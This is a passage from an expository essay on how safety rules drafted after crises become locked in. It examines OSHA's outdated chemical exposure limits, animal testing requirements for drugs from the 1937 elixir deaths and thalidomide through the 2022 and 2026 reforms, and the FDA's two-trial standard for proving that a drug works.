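# Path dependence of safety standards drafted in the aftermath of crises

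## How a safety rule becomes hard to change

Most of the legal limits on chemicals in the air of American workplaces come from a list that an association of industrial hygienists issued in 1968. They are still the law, although OSHA, the federal agency that enforces them, describes many as outdated and inadequate to protect workers' health.

Governments write many safety rules soon after a disaster, when they know little about what went wrong and use whatever tests and numbers are available. A rule written this way may require a technique, such as an animal test or an audit procedure. It may also rely on a metric, a number used to decide who the rule covers or who passes. Both can become outdated. Social scientists call it path dependence when early choices make later alternatives harder to adopt, so that the outcome depends on the order of events. Lock-in is the stage of path dependence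 at which a rule or method stays in use even though people know of a better one and could use it.

### Path dependence in economics and politics

The best-known example of path dependence is the typewriter keyboard. Paul David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, defined a path-dependent sequence as one in which events long past, including chance ones, can strongly influence the eventual outcome. Christopher Sholes had rearranged the keys of his typewriter to stop the typebars from jamming, and Remington took over its manufacture in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had hardly more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival makers soon had designs that avoided the jamming problem, some of them with a more sensible keyboard.

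In David's account, QWERTY became the standard because touch typing, from its beginnings in the late 1880s, used Remington's keyboard. Each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more useful to employers, and each new machine made the skill more useful to typists. Retraining a typist was expensive, while changing the keys on a new machine had become cheap, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY.

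*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), by the economist W. Brian Arthur, gave the idea a mathematical form that he had first set out in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). In the model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Adopters arrive one at a time in an unpredictable order, and each chooses once. Half of them lean towards A and half towards B. Each technology becomes more valuable to adopters as more people adopt it, because experience improves it.

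As a made-up example, suppose that before anyone has adopted either technology, an A-leaning adopter would get 10 from A and 7 from B, and a B-leaning adopter would get the reverse. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its payoff. While A and B have similar numbers of users, everyone chooses the one they lean toward. But if a chance run of A-leaning adopters puts A four users ahead, the next B-leaning adopter also picks A, because 7 plus the number of A's users is now more than 10 plus the number of B's. From then on everyone chooses A and its lead grows. With these numbers, one technology takes over the market after sixteen adopters on average, and each is equally likely to do so.

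This result depends on increasing returns. Arthur showed that if the payoff stays constant or falls as more people adopt, the market splits evenly in the long run, whatever the order of arrival. With increasing returns, a small subsidy to B may shift the market toward B early on, but has no effect after lock-in because the gap in payoffs widens with every adoption.

Paul Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, applied the argument to laws and institutions. He rejected the loose use of "path dependence" to mean only that history matters, and reserved the term for cases where each step makes it harder to turn back. He thought politics was especially prone to this. Citizens have to obey a law even if they dislike it, whereas a worker with a bad employer can look for another. There are no prices to show that a policy is failing, and few competing institutions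 to replace it. Politicians have short time horizons, and most political decision rules favour the status quo.

### When persistence counts as lock-in

Long use of something does not show that it is inferior. In *The Fable of the Keys*, the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis (1990) re-examined the typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than its main rival, the Dvorak keyboard. Their later paper, *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, separates three situations that other writers had not distinguished. An early choice may bind people without harming them, as when someone parts their hair on the left for life. It may turn out badly although nobody could have known better at the time, which is regrettable but not a mistake. Or people may have known of a better, feasible option and still failed to take it. Only this last kind, which they call remediable,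 shows that something has gone wrong.

Liebowitz and Margolis also thought remediable cases of path dependence were rare in markets. In one of Arthur's examples, the first adopter gets 10 from technology A and only 4 from B, but B becomes better for everyone once there are more than thirty adopters. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that if adopters can see this and expect enough others to join them, they will choose B from the start. If adopters cannot see it, someone who can will profit by owning B and subsidising its first users.

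David (1997), in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, replied that Liebowitz and Margolis's classification was of limited use to historians and misleading for policy, though he agreed that path dependence does not by itself imply market failure. Pierson's reply seems stronger for safety rules. Nobody can patent a better institution or raise venture capital to build it, so the market remedies Liebowitz and Margolis had in mind are mostly missing for replacing a law.

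They are still right, though, that a rule's survival alone does not show that it is locked in. Under the test that follows from their objection, a safety rule is locked in if people know of a better method, the method is available, and the rule prevents its use. An old rule is not locked in if it works well or if nobody knows how to improve it.

OSHA's workplace exposure limits fit most of this pattern. The head of the agency called them "dangerously out of date" in 2015, and 95 percent had not been updated since 1971, according to ISHN's *OSHA* (2015). Better limits are known. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, OSHA's research counterpart, recommends limits for 667 substances, while OSHA's cover fewer than 500, according to LHSFNA's *The Problem with Relying Too Much on PELs*. Tighter limits are also already in use. OSHA reports that many large companies set their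 own and that California enforces an extensive list. In November 2026, a California board proposed a much lower limit for the solvent trichloroethylene, which it expects to cut workers' lifetime cancer risk from 106 cases per 1,000 to one, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *California Proposes Much Lower Worker Exposure Limit for Cancer-Causing TCE* (2026).

It is less clear whether the federal rule keeps better limits out of use. The rule sets a minimum, so employers are free to do better but are not required to. Not every newer limit is ready to become law, either. The hygienists' association bases its values on health alone and, as OSHA notes, does not want governments to adopt them without also considering cost and feasibility.

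### What holds a safety rule in place

A safety rule becomes hard to change because amending it requires votes, money has already been spent on compliance, some professions and firms depend on it for their income, and officials fear being blamed for relaxing it.

Amending a statute in the United States normally takes majorities in both houses of Congress and the president's signature, so opponents of change usually win if nothing happens. An agency can amend its own regulations without a vote in Congress, but it has to follow set procedures and then defend the result in court. In 1992 the law professor Thomas McGarity called the resulting slowness the "ossification" of rulemaking. The Cato Institute's *Embracing Ossification* describes his view that it was pushing agencies towards setting policy by other means. In 1989, for example, OSHA tried to revise hundreds of exposure limits in a single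 rule, but a federal appeals court struck the rule down and the agency had to go back to the limits of 1971. OSHA raised the subject again in *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014), but the old limits are still in force.

Money already spent also makes a rule harder to change, though less visibly. In *Sticky Regulations*, the law professor Aaron Nielson (2018) defends slow procedures on the ground that firms will make long-term investments only if they trust a rule to last until they have recovered the cost. Such investment is a benefit, but it also gives firms a reason to defend the rule. Economists usually advise ignoring costs that cannot be recovered. Pierson points out that this advice does not fit here, because the existing equipment and training continue to produce returns, while any replacement would require new investment before it produced any. According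 to James Coleman, whose research on power generation is discussed in *In-House Regulators*, companies invest even on the basis of rules that regulators have only proposed.

Rules also create occupations. Pierson argues that institutions and policies encourage people to acquire specialised skills, build relationships and form identities around them. A rule that requires a certain test gives work to the laboratories that run it and the consultants who prepare firms for it. These people have a lot to lose from a change and are few enough to organise against it. A better test would benefit many more people, but each would gain only a little, so most will leave the lobbying to someone else. The experts whom officials consult about replacing the test are also likely to be specialists in it.

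The fear of blame grows out of a common feeling after crises that officials should have seen the danger and done more, which Bennear (2017) calls "policy regret" in *Economic analysis, risk regulation, and the dynamics of policy regret*. An official who relaxed a rule shortly before an accident would be an obvious target, while one who left an outdated rule in place will rarely be criticized, because the rule's costs are spread out and hard to trace. The Cicero Institute, which campaigns against heavy regulation, likewise finds in *Confronting Regulatory Inertia* that officials have few incentives to withdraw or even review old rules. This force is the hardest of the four to observe, since an official who does nothing seldom has to give a reason.

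### What a crisis adds

None of these forces requires a disaster, and the 1971 exposure limits did not follow one. But a crisis changes how a rule comes into being. Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible harm that moves a problem to the top of the political agenda. The term is familiar from John Kingdon's work on how governments set their agendas, and Thomas Birkland later studied disasters as focusing events. In Kingdon's account, advocates develop proposals for years and wait for a moment when politicians will listen. That moment is short and leaves little time to draft anything new, so legislators tend to respond to the crisis by adopting an off-the-shelf proposal, a draft rule that already existed.

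According to *Assessing Regulations in the Wake of Disaster* in The Regulatory Review, the policy scholars Christopher Carrigan and Cary Coglianese argue that after a disaster, critics and lawmakers typically blame regulation first, act quickly on incomplete facts, and promote pet projects that had lacked support. They add that some activities carry a risk that no rule can remove, so a disaster does not by itself prove that the rules failed. The legal scholar Roberta Romano has formulated a similar criticism of financial legislation as an "iron law". She recommends sunset clauses, under which a rule expires on a set date unless lawmakers renew it.

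An off-the-shelf proposal that experts have debated for ten years may be much better than one that legislative staff write in three weeks. But it addresses an earlier problem, and its techniques and metrics date from that time too.

The public also expects to see something done, which probably favours measures that people can see and count, such as a mandatory test, a certificate or a numerical threshold, over slower work like training inspectors.

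The rule was easy to enact because the crisis had silenced much of the usual opposition. Once the crisis passes, amending the rule takes the usual number of votes at a time when few voters are paying attention. In terms of Arthur's model, the crisis suddenly puts one technology far ahead of its competitor, before anyone has learned much about either.

Not every disaster leads to new rules. In *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) note that mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may not have led to significant changes in regulation, while the Acid Rain Program of 1990 came without a preceding crisis. They also repeat an earlier warning that the link between crises and regulation is so widely believed that hardly anyone has examined it. Studies of post-crisis rules, including theirs, mostly start from crises that produced rules, so they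 can show how such rules develop but are a poor guide to how often crises produce them.

### Instrument levels and types of rule

The strength of the four forces depends on the requirement's place in the hierarchy of rules, or its instrument level. Requirements at higher levels are generally harder to change.

| Instrument level | Who can change it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, normally with the president's signature | The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 |
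| Agency regulation | The agency, usually after public notice and comment, subject to court review | OSHA's tables of exposure limits |
| Executive order | The president alone | Executive Order 12291 of 1981, on benefit-cost analysis |
| Guidance | The agency, usually without a formal procedure | OSHA's advice to consider newer limits alongside its own |
| Technical standard | The body that publishes it | The hygienists' list of 1968 |

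The ranking is only a rough guide. President Reagan's Executive Order 12291 told agencies to weigh costs against benefits for any regulation costing $100 million or more a year. Bennear recounts that the next president kept the order and that President Clinton replaced it with a similar one. The requirement survived two changes of administration even though a president could have dropped it with a signature.

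Regulations can also be less stable than the literature on ossification suggests. In *Sticky Regulations and Net Neutrality*, Nielson uses the dispute over rules for internet providers to argue that agencies can reverse course fairly easily on controversial subjects, and that legislation is better where stability matters. Both descriptions are probably right for different rules, since a new administration will put effort into reversing a famous rule, while a table of chemical limits can go unrevised for decades.

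A safety rule can also become harder to change when the government writes a voluntary standard into law. The hygienists' association can revise its limits whenever the science changes. But Congress allowed the newly created OSHA to adopt existing federal standards, including limits that an earlier federal rule had taken from the association's 1968 list. Once OSHA adopted them, changing the legal limits meant changing a federal regulation, even if the association revised its own list.

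A prescriptive rule specifies the measures to take, such as installing a certain kind of ventilation in a workshop. A performance-based rule specifies the result to achieve and leaves the means open. Regulators often prefer performance-based rules in fields where technology changes quickly, since firms can adopt better techniques without waiting for an amendment. Exposure limits are largely performance-based, because they set a concentration in the air and leave employers much of the choice of how to reach it. A factory can therefore use ventilation equipment developed after 1968 and still be required to meet only the limits on the 1968 list.

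## Animal tests for drugs after the 1937 elixir deaths and thalidomide

Unlike OSHA's exposure limits, the American rules on testing new drugs came out of two disasters. The rules established a particular technique, testing a new drug on animals before giving it to people. Critics cite this as a clear case of lock-in. Their case is strong for some drugs and weak for others, and the statute mattered less than they tend to assume.

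### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1938 Act

In 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the southern states wanted sulfanilamide as a liquid. Doctors had been using tablets and powders of the drug safely against streptococcal infections. The company's chief chemist found that it dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), the company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity, and then sent out 633 shipments. More than 100 people in 15 states, many of them children with sore throats, died with symptoms of kidney failure.

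Selling an untested drug was legal. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no power to recover it. Inspectors recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons.

A bill to replace the weak drug law of 1906 had been before Congress since 1933, when Senator Royal Copeland of New York introduced it. Lehnhard (1973), in *A Legislative History of the Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*, counts five years of hearings and four major revisions. Makers of patent medicines wanted to limit the government's power to seize their products, and apple growers feared stricter limits on the lead and arsenic left by insecticide sprays. Another fight was over which agency should police advertising.

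Scholars now commonly observe that new regulatory statutes follow crises or scandals, as Carpenter and Sin (2007) note in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*. Most of the 1938 Act, including its sections on food, cosmetics and labels, had already been drafted when the elixir deaths won it votes, which makes it an example of Kingdon's off-the-shelf proposal. The section on new drugs had a different origin. Copeland's earlier bills might well not have kept the elixir off the market, since none of them required a company to prove a drug safe before selling it. After the deaths he introduced a short separate bill that did, and the Senate passed it without debate in May 1938. A House committee then put a fuller version into the main bill. The FDA's *Part II*, a chapter of the agency's official history, also credits the public outcry with both reshaping the drug provisions and getting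 the bill passed.

Congress wrote the law's drug safety provision faster than the rest, but left the choice of test methods quite open. A manufacturer had to send the FDA full reports of its safety investigations, and could begin selling unless the agency objected within a set period. The FDA could object if the reports did not include "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable". Lehnhard's summary of the Act does not mention animal tests. Ballentine thinks a few simple animal tests would have exposed the elixir's danger, but so would a look through the medical journals.

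### Thalidomide

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957. Doctors in many countries also prescribed it for morning sickness. In late 1961 the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz and the Australian obstetrician William McBride linked it to a sudden rise in babies born with missing or shortened limbs. The drug caused these defects if a woman took it between roughly the third and fifth weeks after conception, often before she knew she was pregnant. It harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide.

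The United States largely escaped the thalidomide disaster. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, repeatedly refused the American application from 1960 on because the evidence of safety was poor, and later because some long-term users had developed nerve damage. Ballentine credits the 1938 section on new drugs with sparing the country a disaster like Germany's. That seems right, but it was the duty to prove safety before sale that helped, since Kelsey had no animal result pointing to birth defects.

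Grünenthal had not tested thalidomide on pregnant animals before selling it. Tests on rats would probably have found little, because in rats the drug mostly reduces litter size and rarely deforms the pups. In 1962 George Somers, of the drug's British distributor, gave it to pregnant New Zealand White rabbits and got deformities much like those in children exposed in the womb. Other strains of rabbit proved less sensitive.

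Biologists worked out the reason about fifty years later. In 2010 Takumi Ito, Hiroshi Handa and colleagues showed that thalidomide binds to cereblon, a protein that helps cells mark other proteins for destruction. In 2018 a group including Katherine Donovan and Eric Fischer found that the drug makes human cereblon destroy SALL4, a protein that an embryo needs to form its limbs. People who inherit a faulty SALL4 gene can have similar deformities. Rat and mouse cereblon differs from the human form at a point that blocks this effect, but rabbit cereblon matches the human form there. Rat and mouse SALL4 also differs from the human form. In 1962 nobody could have predicted from first principles which species would react to the drug as humans do.

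As in 1938, Congress already had a bill before it. In October 1962 it passed the Drug Amendments, which required companies to show that a drug works. The amendments also closed a gap in the 1938 Act, which had exempted drugs under investigation from the proof of safety. The American company seeking approval for thalidomide had used that exemption to give more than two million tablets to over a thousand doctors, and at least 17 American children had thalidomide injuries. Congress now allowed the FDA to make the exemption conditional on reports of "preclinical tests (including tests on animals)" adequate to justify giving the drug to people. The four words in brackets are the animal-testing requirement that campaigners spent decades trying to remove. They were added to the rule on human trials in 1962, though some campaigners date the requirement to 1938.

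### The three-segment scheme of 1966

The statute did not specify which animals to use or how to use them. In January 1966, the FDA sent drug companies guidelines that did. The guidelines divided reproduction into three segments, each with its own study.

| Study | When the animals receive the drug | What the laboratory looks for | Usual species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment I, fertility | Males for at least 60 days before mating, females for 14 days before mating and through pregnancy | Failure to mate or conceive, early loss of embryos | Rat |
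| Segment II, birth defects | While the organs form: about days 6 to 15 of pregnancy in rats, 6 to 18 in rabbits | Dead, stunted or malformed fetuses | A rodent and a non-rodent, usually rat and rabbit |
| Segment III, birth and nursing | The last third of pregnancy until weaning | Difficult births, poor survival and growth of the young | Rat |

In segment II the laboratory removes the fetuses shortly before birth, because rats and rabbits tend to eat malformed newborns. Staff count the dead and living, weigh them, and inspect each one from the outside. They then dissect some to look for organ defects and stain others to examine the skeleton. At least two groups of pregnant animals get different doses, and a control group gets none.

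Thalidomide clearly shaped the test design. It concentrates dosing on the few days when limbs and organs form, and it adds a second species because the first might be unaffected by a harmful drug, as rats largely were by thalidomide. These choices were sensible given what people knew in 1966.

Regulators and drug companies from the United States, Europe and Japan set up the body now called the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) in 1990, so that companies would not have to repeat the same tests for each market. Its 1993 guideline on reproductive toxicity, S5, replaced the three segments with six stages of the life cycle, from before mating to the sexual maturity of the offspring, and gave companies some freedom to combine studies. But the design it described as likely to suit most drugs was still a set of three studies, all using rats, with a second species, preferably the rabbit,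 added for birth defects.

Its stated reasons for using the rabbit were partly practical, since laboratories already had extensive background data on it and could easily obtain it. This is an example of Arthur's increasing returns. Any group of fetuses will include some that are malformed by chance, and a toxicologist with records of thousands of untreated litters can judge whether three cases in a new study are more than chance. Every study in New Zealand White rabbits makes the next one easier to interpret. A new test starts without such records, even if its biology is closer to ours.

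The scheme did change in its details. After scientists found that treating males for a shorter time caught most effects on fertility, ICH cut the treatment period before mating from 60 days or more to as little as two weeks. The larger revision came in 2020 with S5(R3). A company may now in some cases use a qualified alternative assay, such as a test in cultured cells or zebrafish embryos, to postpone or replace part of the animal work. These cases include drugs whose mechanism already suggests that they will harm a fetus, drugs for life-threatening diseases, and drugs for diseases of old age. A company may also skip the second species if the first shows clear harm at doses like those in patients. S5(R3) recommends no particular assay, and the company has to show that the one it uses is reliable, in part by testing it on reference compounds.

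### How well rats and rabbits predict birth defects

In 1985, Victor Frankos of the FDA published a comparison of animal and human findings on birth defects. Of 38 substances known or suspected to cause defects in people, all but one had caused them in at least one animal species. About 80 percent had caused defects in rats and about 60 percent in rabbits. Of 165 substances with no sign of causing defects in people, only about half had caused none in rats and about 70 percent had caused none in rabbits.

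What those rates mean for a new drug depends on how common harmful drugs are. If, for illustration, 5 of every 100 new drugs caused birth defects, Frankos's figures for rats imply that the test would flag 4 of those 5 and about 47 of the 95 harmless drugs. Only 4 of the 51 flagged drugs would be harmful, so a positive result is weak evidence of danger. Of the 49 drugs that passed, one would be harmful, so a negative result is fairly reassuring. Critics and defenders of the tests can therefore both cite the same data accurately.

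Jarrod Bailey, Andrew Knight and Jonathan Balcombe, who argued in 2005 for replacing these studies with laboratory tests on cells, found much worse performance. They pooled published results across species and calculated that positive and negative predictions were each right barely more than half the time. These rates depend on the share of harmful substances among those tested, and that share is higher among chemicals that somebody had reason to test than in a typical set of new drugs. The three also found that results often differed between species, which is harder to explain this way.

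Peter Theunissen and colleagues measured that disagreement in 2016 with data on 379 pharmaceuticals that companies had tested in both rats and rabbits. Of these, 282 harmed embryos or fetuses in at least one species, and 118 did so in only one. For 24 drugs, one species produced malformed fetuses and the other showed no harm to its young. They concluded that testing in both species is more likely to catch a harmful drug than testing in either alone. Because the study compared only rats and rabbits, it cannot show which species' results matched the drugs' effects in people.

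Evidence on other kinds of harm is more favourable. In 2000 Harry Olson and colleagues examined 150 drugs that had proved toxic in clinical trials and found that animal studies had shown the same type of toxicity in 71 percent of cases. Rodent studies alone had done so in 43 percent. Because the sample included only toxic drugs, the study could not measure how often animal tests give false alarms.

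Defenders also point to particular harms that animal tests predicted. The acne drug isotretinoin caused malformations in animals before it went on sale in 1982, so the American label warned against use in pregnancy from the start. Some pregnant women took it regardless, and in 1985 Edward Lammer and colleagues reported 21 malformed infants among 154 exposed pregnancies. The warning presumably kept many other women from taking it. Cases like this are bound to be undercounted, since a company that drops a drug after a bad rabbit study never finds out what it would have done to people. For the same reason, useful drugs that companies dropped needlessly are also undercounted.

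### Statute, regulation and habit

Before 2022, three instrument levels bore on animal testing, and they differed in how much they demanded.

Under the statute's 1962 wording, the FDA's rules "may, within the discretion of the Secretary" require reports of animal tests, so the agency could require them but did not have to. Its regulation on starting human trials required safety data, but these could come from studies "involving laboratory animals or in vitro" (in cells or tissue outside the body). Other passages were written as if animal data would be included, for instance by requiring a summary of the drug's toxic effects "in animals and in vitro". The two-species scheme for birth defects appeared only in guidance, which companies may depart from if they can persuade the agency that another approach is as good.

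An FDA background paper on alternative methods says the agency's existing rules permit and encourage them, but also that animal testing "plays a critical role". In draft guidance of March 2026, the FDA similarly said that companies must submit nonclinical data before human trials and that many of the studies have "traditionally" used animals.

Press and political accounts tend to overstate what the statute required before the 2022 reform. Clinical Trials Arena's *FDA to phase out animal testing with AI and lab-based models* describes the reform as the first authorisation of non-animal methods in preclinical testing, and the Office of Senator Booker's *Booker, Colleagues Reintroduce FDA Modernization Act 3.0* calls the old provision a longstanding requirement for mandatory animal testing. These accounts probably don't overstate what companies experienced, though. A rabbit study costs little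 next to a clinical trial, and a company that leaves it out risks a delay of months if a reviewer asks for it after all, so almost any company will pay for it.

### Taking the word "animal" out

The FDA Modernization Act 2.0 became law in December 2022 as part of a large spending bill. It replaced the phrase "preclinical tests (including tests on animals)" with "nonclinical tests", which it defined to cover cell-based assays, organ chips (small devices lined with living human cells that imitate an organ), computer models and animal tests. The Act did not ban any animal tests. Rise for Animals' *FDA Wants to Drop "Animal" from Its Rules. Let's Lock It In* (2026) points out that it also did not order the FDA to amend its own regulations, and the agency left them unchanged for nearly four years.

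In April 2025 the FDA went further in a roadmap, a planning document with no legal force. According to Humane World for Animals (2026), a campaign group that had petitioned the agency the year before, the roadmap aimed to make animal experiments the exception in drug evaluation. The agency began with monoclonal antibodies, engineered proteins that attach to one specific target in the body. This choice makes sense because many antibodies recognise only the human version of their target and do nothing in most animals, so companies have had to use monkeys. Even a monkey's immune system may attack a human antibody and spoil a long study. Animal testing of antibodies is the clearest candidate for lock-in in drug testing, since toxicologists have long known that they learn little about some of these drugs from the standard animal study.

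By April 2026 the FDA had set up a permanent route for qualifying new testing tools and a partnership with the National Institutes of Health, according to PharmTech (2026). On 21 September it issued a direct final rule, a short procedure for changes that an agency expects nobody to oppose. The rule replaces "animal tests" and "animal studies" with "nonclinical tests" and "nonclinical studies" across the regulations. The FDA (2026) stressed that the rule does not prohibit animal studies or change the standard of evidence. Alongside the rule, it published 25 examples of accepted uses of newer methods.

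The rule is not yet in force. The public can comment until 7 December 2026, and a significant adverse comment would make the FDA withdraw the rule and start again with the slower standard procedure. Otherwise it takes effect on 4 February 2027 at the earliest. Rise for Animals notes that the FDA does not expect the new wording to change what drug developers already do.

Congress has meanwhile been working on a law to require the same change. The Senate passed a first version of the FDA Modernization Act 3.0 in the previous Congress and another in December 2025. The House passed its own bill on 20 July 2026, but the two chambers have not agreed on one text, so there is no law yet. The bill would give the FDA a year to publish a rule aligning its regulations with the 2022 Act. *House Passes FDA Modernization Act 3.0* (Office of Congressman Buchanan, 2026) quotes one of the bill's House sponsors,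 Representative Harshbarger, who said that the agency already has the authority and that the bill "simply directs the FDA to follow through".

Supporters of a statute argue that a later administration could reverse an agency rule. That worry is plausible. *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026) reports that Kyle Diamantas, who announced the September rule as acting commissioner, resigned with effect from 4 December. He had held the post only since May, when the previous commissioner, Marty Makary, resigned. Campaigners who spent years trying to remove the old phrase now want Congress to make its replacement equally hard to remove. This is less risky than it sounds, because "nonclinical tests" names no technique and would not need amending when a better one appears.

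The change in wording does not settle how regulators compare old and new methods. Rise for Animals objects that the FDA treats animal studies as appropriate until someone shows otherwise, but requires alternatives to pass validation first, which animal studies never had to do. The history supports this, since nobody validated the 1966 scheme against a list of known human hazards before companies began to rely on it, and Frankos's comparison came nineteen years later. S5(R3) also includes some reference compounds for judging new assays because of their effects in animals, so an assay that matched human results but not rat results could look worse than it is.

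There is still a good reason to hold new methods to a higher standard than animal tests. No combination of cell tests and computer models yet reproduces a whole pregnancy, with a placenta, a mother's metabolism and organs that form in sequence. Animal studies for birth defects are therefore not a case of lock-in, because no better full replacement exists. For antibodies that act only on human targets, a better approach often does exist, and animal tests stayed in use mainly because reviewers expected them and companies were cautious.

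The international agreement that spread the tests also slows their replacement. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States, Europe and Japan needs data that all the regulators will accept, so an FDA waiver saves no animals if another agency still requires the study. Experts who reviewed the roadmap after its first year found that it had already had an effect, but that international harmonisation and scaling remained difficult, according to RAPS's *Experts say FDA's plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success*.

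## Two clinical trials as the test of whether a drug works

The Drug Amendments of 1962, which brought animal tests into the drug statute, also required companies to prove that a new drug works. They are often called the Kefauver–Harris amendments, after Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee and Representative Oren Harris of Arkansas. Congress passed them because of thalidomide, but requiring proof of effectiveness would not have kept thalidomide off the market, since it was an effective sedative. Kefauver had wanted the requirement for a reason other than thalidomide.

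### A price inquiry overtaken by a disaster

Kefauver, who chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, opened hearings on drug prices in December 1959. His staff found that one company sold a hormone for more than seventy times what it paid for the ingredient. Doctors then testified that companies charged high prices for slight variations on older drugs, with little evidence that the new versions were better or even worked. Kefauver's 1961 bill would have required companies to license patented drugs to competitors after three years and to prove that new drugs were effective. The American Medical Association opposed requiring proof of effectiveness, arguing that doctors should judge this for themselves.

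By the summer of 1962 a Senate committee had removed the licensing provision and the bill had stalled. In July the *Washington Post* reported how Frances Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the American market. Congress then passed a strengthened bill without a dissenting vote, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October. The new law omitted the price measures that had prompted the inquiry. Its rule on effectiveness was an existing proposal that addressed a different problem from the one in the news.

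### How "investigations" came to mean two trials

The amendments required "substantial evidence" that a drug has the effect its maker claims. In law, that phrase usually means less proof than the balance of probabilities requires. Congress made the standard demanding by defining it as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations", from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug works.

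A controlled investigation compares patients who receive the drug with similar patients who do not. In the strongest version, researchers assign patients at random, and neither patients nor doctors know who received the drug until the trial ends. This technique was still new in 1962, as the British trial of streptomycin against tuberculosis, which historians usually count as the first modern randomised trial, was published only fourteen years earlier. In 1970 the FDA issued a regulation describing what a well-controlled study needs, including a valid comparison group and steps to limit bias.

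Neither the statute nor that regulation specified a number of trials or a statistical cutoff. The FDA relied on the plural "investigations" and, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *A Guide to FDA’s Evolving Interpretation*, read the law as generally requiring at least two trials, "each convincing on its own", with exceptions in particular circumstances. For the cutoff, it followed statisticians' existing practice of asking for a p-value below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the drug had no effect. The statistician Ronald Fisher had recommended 0.05 in the 1920s largely because it was convenient.

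### What a second trial adds

If a drug does nothing, chance alone will produce a p-value below 0.05 in 5 percent of trials, but in half of these the placebo group will look better. The probability that the useless drug appears to work is therefore 0.025, or 1 in 40. If two independent trials must both succeed, the probability is 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625, or 1 in 1,600.

Requiring a second trial also keeps out some useful drugs. In a made-up example, 1,000 drugs reach their final trials, half of them are useful, and each trial has a 90 percent chance of detecting a useful drug. With one trial, 450 useful drugs and about 12 useless ones pass. With two trials, almost no useless drugs pass, but only 405 useful ones do.

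One large trial can do better on both counts. If it enrolled as many patients as the two trials together and had to meet the 1-in-1,600 standard on its own, about 456 useful drugs would pass, and almost no useless ones would. Guarding against chance results is therefore a poor reason to require two trials, provided the single trial is large and its cutoff is strict.

Better reasons for a second trial are the errors that a strict cutoff does not prevent. A trial may have a hidden bias, its result may depend on an unusual group of patients or hospitals, and occasionally an investigator invents data. Adding patients to the same trial does not fix these problems. FDA (1995), replying to companies that wanted approval on a single pivotal study, said that confidence in a result ordinarily comes from independently replicating it.

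The figure of 1 in 1,600 also assumes that the company runs exactly two trials. If it runs five trials of a useless drug, the chance that at least two succeed is about 1 in 170. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues looked up the FDA's judgments of 74 trials of twelve approved antidepressants and found that the agency had considered only 38 positive. Most of those drugs probably do have a modest effect, which individual trials often miss. But two successes are weaker evidence when several other trials failed, and a rule that only counts successes doesn't account for the failures.

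### The drugs already on sale

The 1962 amendments also applied to drugs that the FDA had cleared since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. In 1966 the agency asked the National Academy of Sciences to review these drugs, and the Academy set up thirty panels of specialists. The FDA then used the panels' ratings to make decisions under its Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI) programme.

By 1984 the FDA had found 2,225 of 3,443 products effective and 1,051 not effective, with 167 still pending. Nearly a third of the products had been on sale, many of them for decades, without doing what their makers claimed. Some companies resisted, including Upjohn, which kept selling Panalba, a combination of two antibiotics, after the panels judged it ineffective as a combination, and stopped only when it lost in court. In 1973 the Supreme Court upheld the FDA's power to require well-controlled studies,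 so doctors' testimonials about their own patients were no longer enough.

DESI is the best evidence that Congress chose a sound technique. Comparison with proper controls exposed a thousand ineffective products that prescribing experience had not. But the review did not need a second trial to do this, since most of these products lacked even one good study in their favour.

### Fewer new drugs

The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known attack on the amendments in 1973. Using data from before 1962, he estimated how the number of new drugs depended on the size of the market, and projected about 40 new drugs a year after 1962. The actual number was about 16. Peltzman also found little sign that the law had saved patients much money on useless drugs, since doctors' demand for new drugs held up about as well before 1962 as after. He estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent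 to a 5 to 10 percent tax on prescription drugs.

Other economists objected in 1975 that doctors' demand is a poor measure of a drug's value, because doctors often cannot tell whether a drug works. DESI only partly supports this objection, because many of the products that failed were combinations and copies, while Peltzman counted new chemical substances.

In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas tested the other half of Peltzman's argument, the fall in new drugs, by comparing the United States with Britain. Britain began reviewing drugs for safety after thalidomide but did not require proof of effectiveness until the 1970s. They calculated that between the start and the end of the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. Something other than the American law was evidently making new drugs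 harder to find, but the larger fall in the United States suggests that the law made the problem considerably worse.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has questioned whether 1962 marked such a sharp break. *Reputation and Power* (2010) describes how FDA medical officers in the 1950s were already using their authority over safety to ask whether drugs worked, so the amendments partly wrote existing practice into law. Carpenter also argued that strict review gives doctors and patients reason to trust new drugs, which benefits the companies that sell them. If he is right, Peltzman's comparison overstates both the change and its cost.

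None of these studies measured the burden of the second trial separately. The 1962 law also ended the rule that a drug could go on sale unless the FDA objected in time, and it gave the agency control over human testing. Either change could have slowed companies down.

### Exceptions become the usual practice

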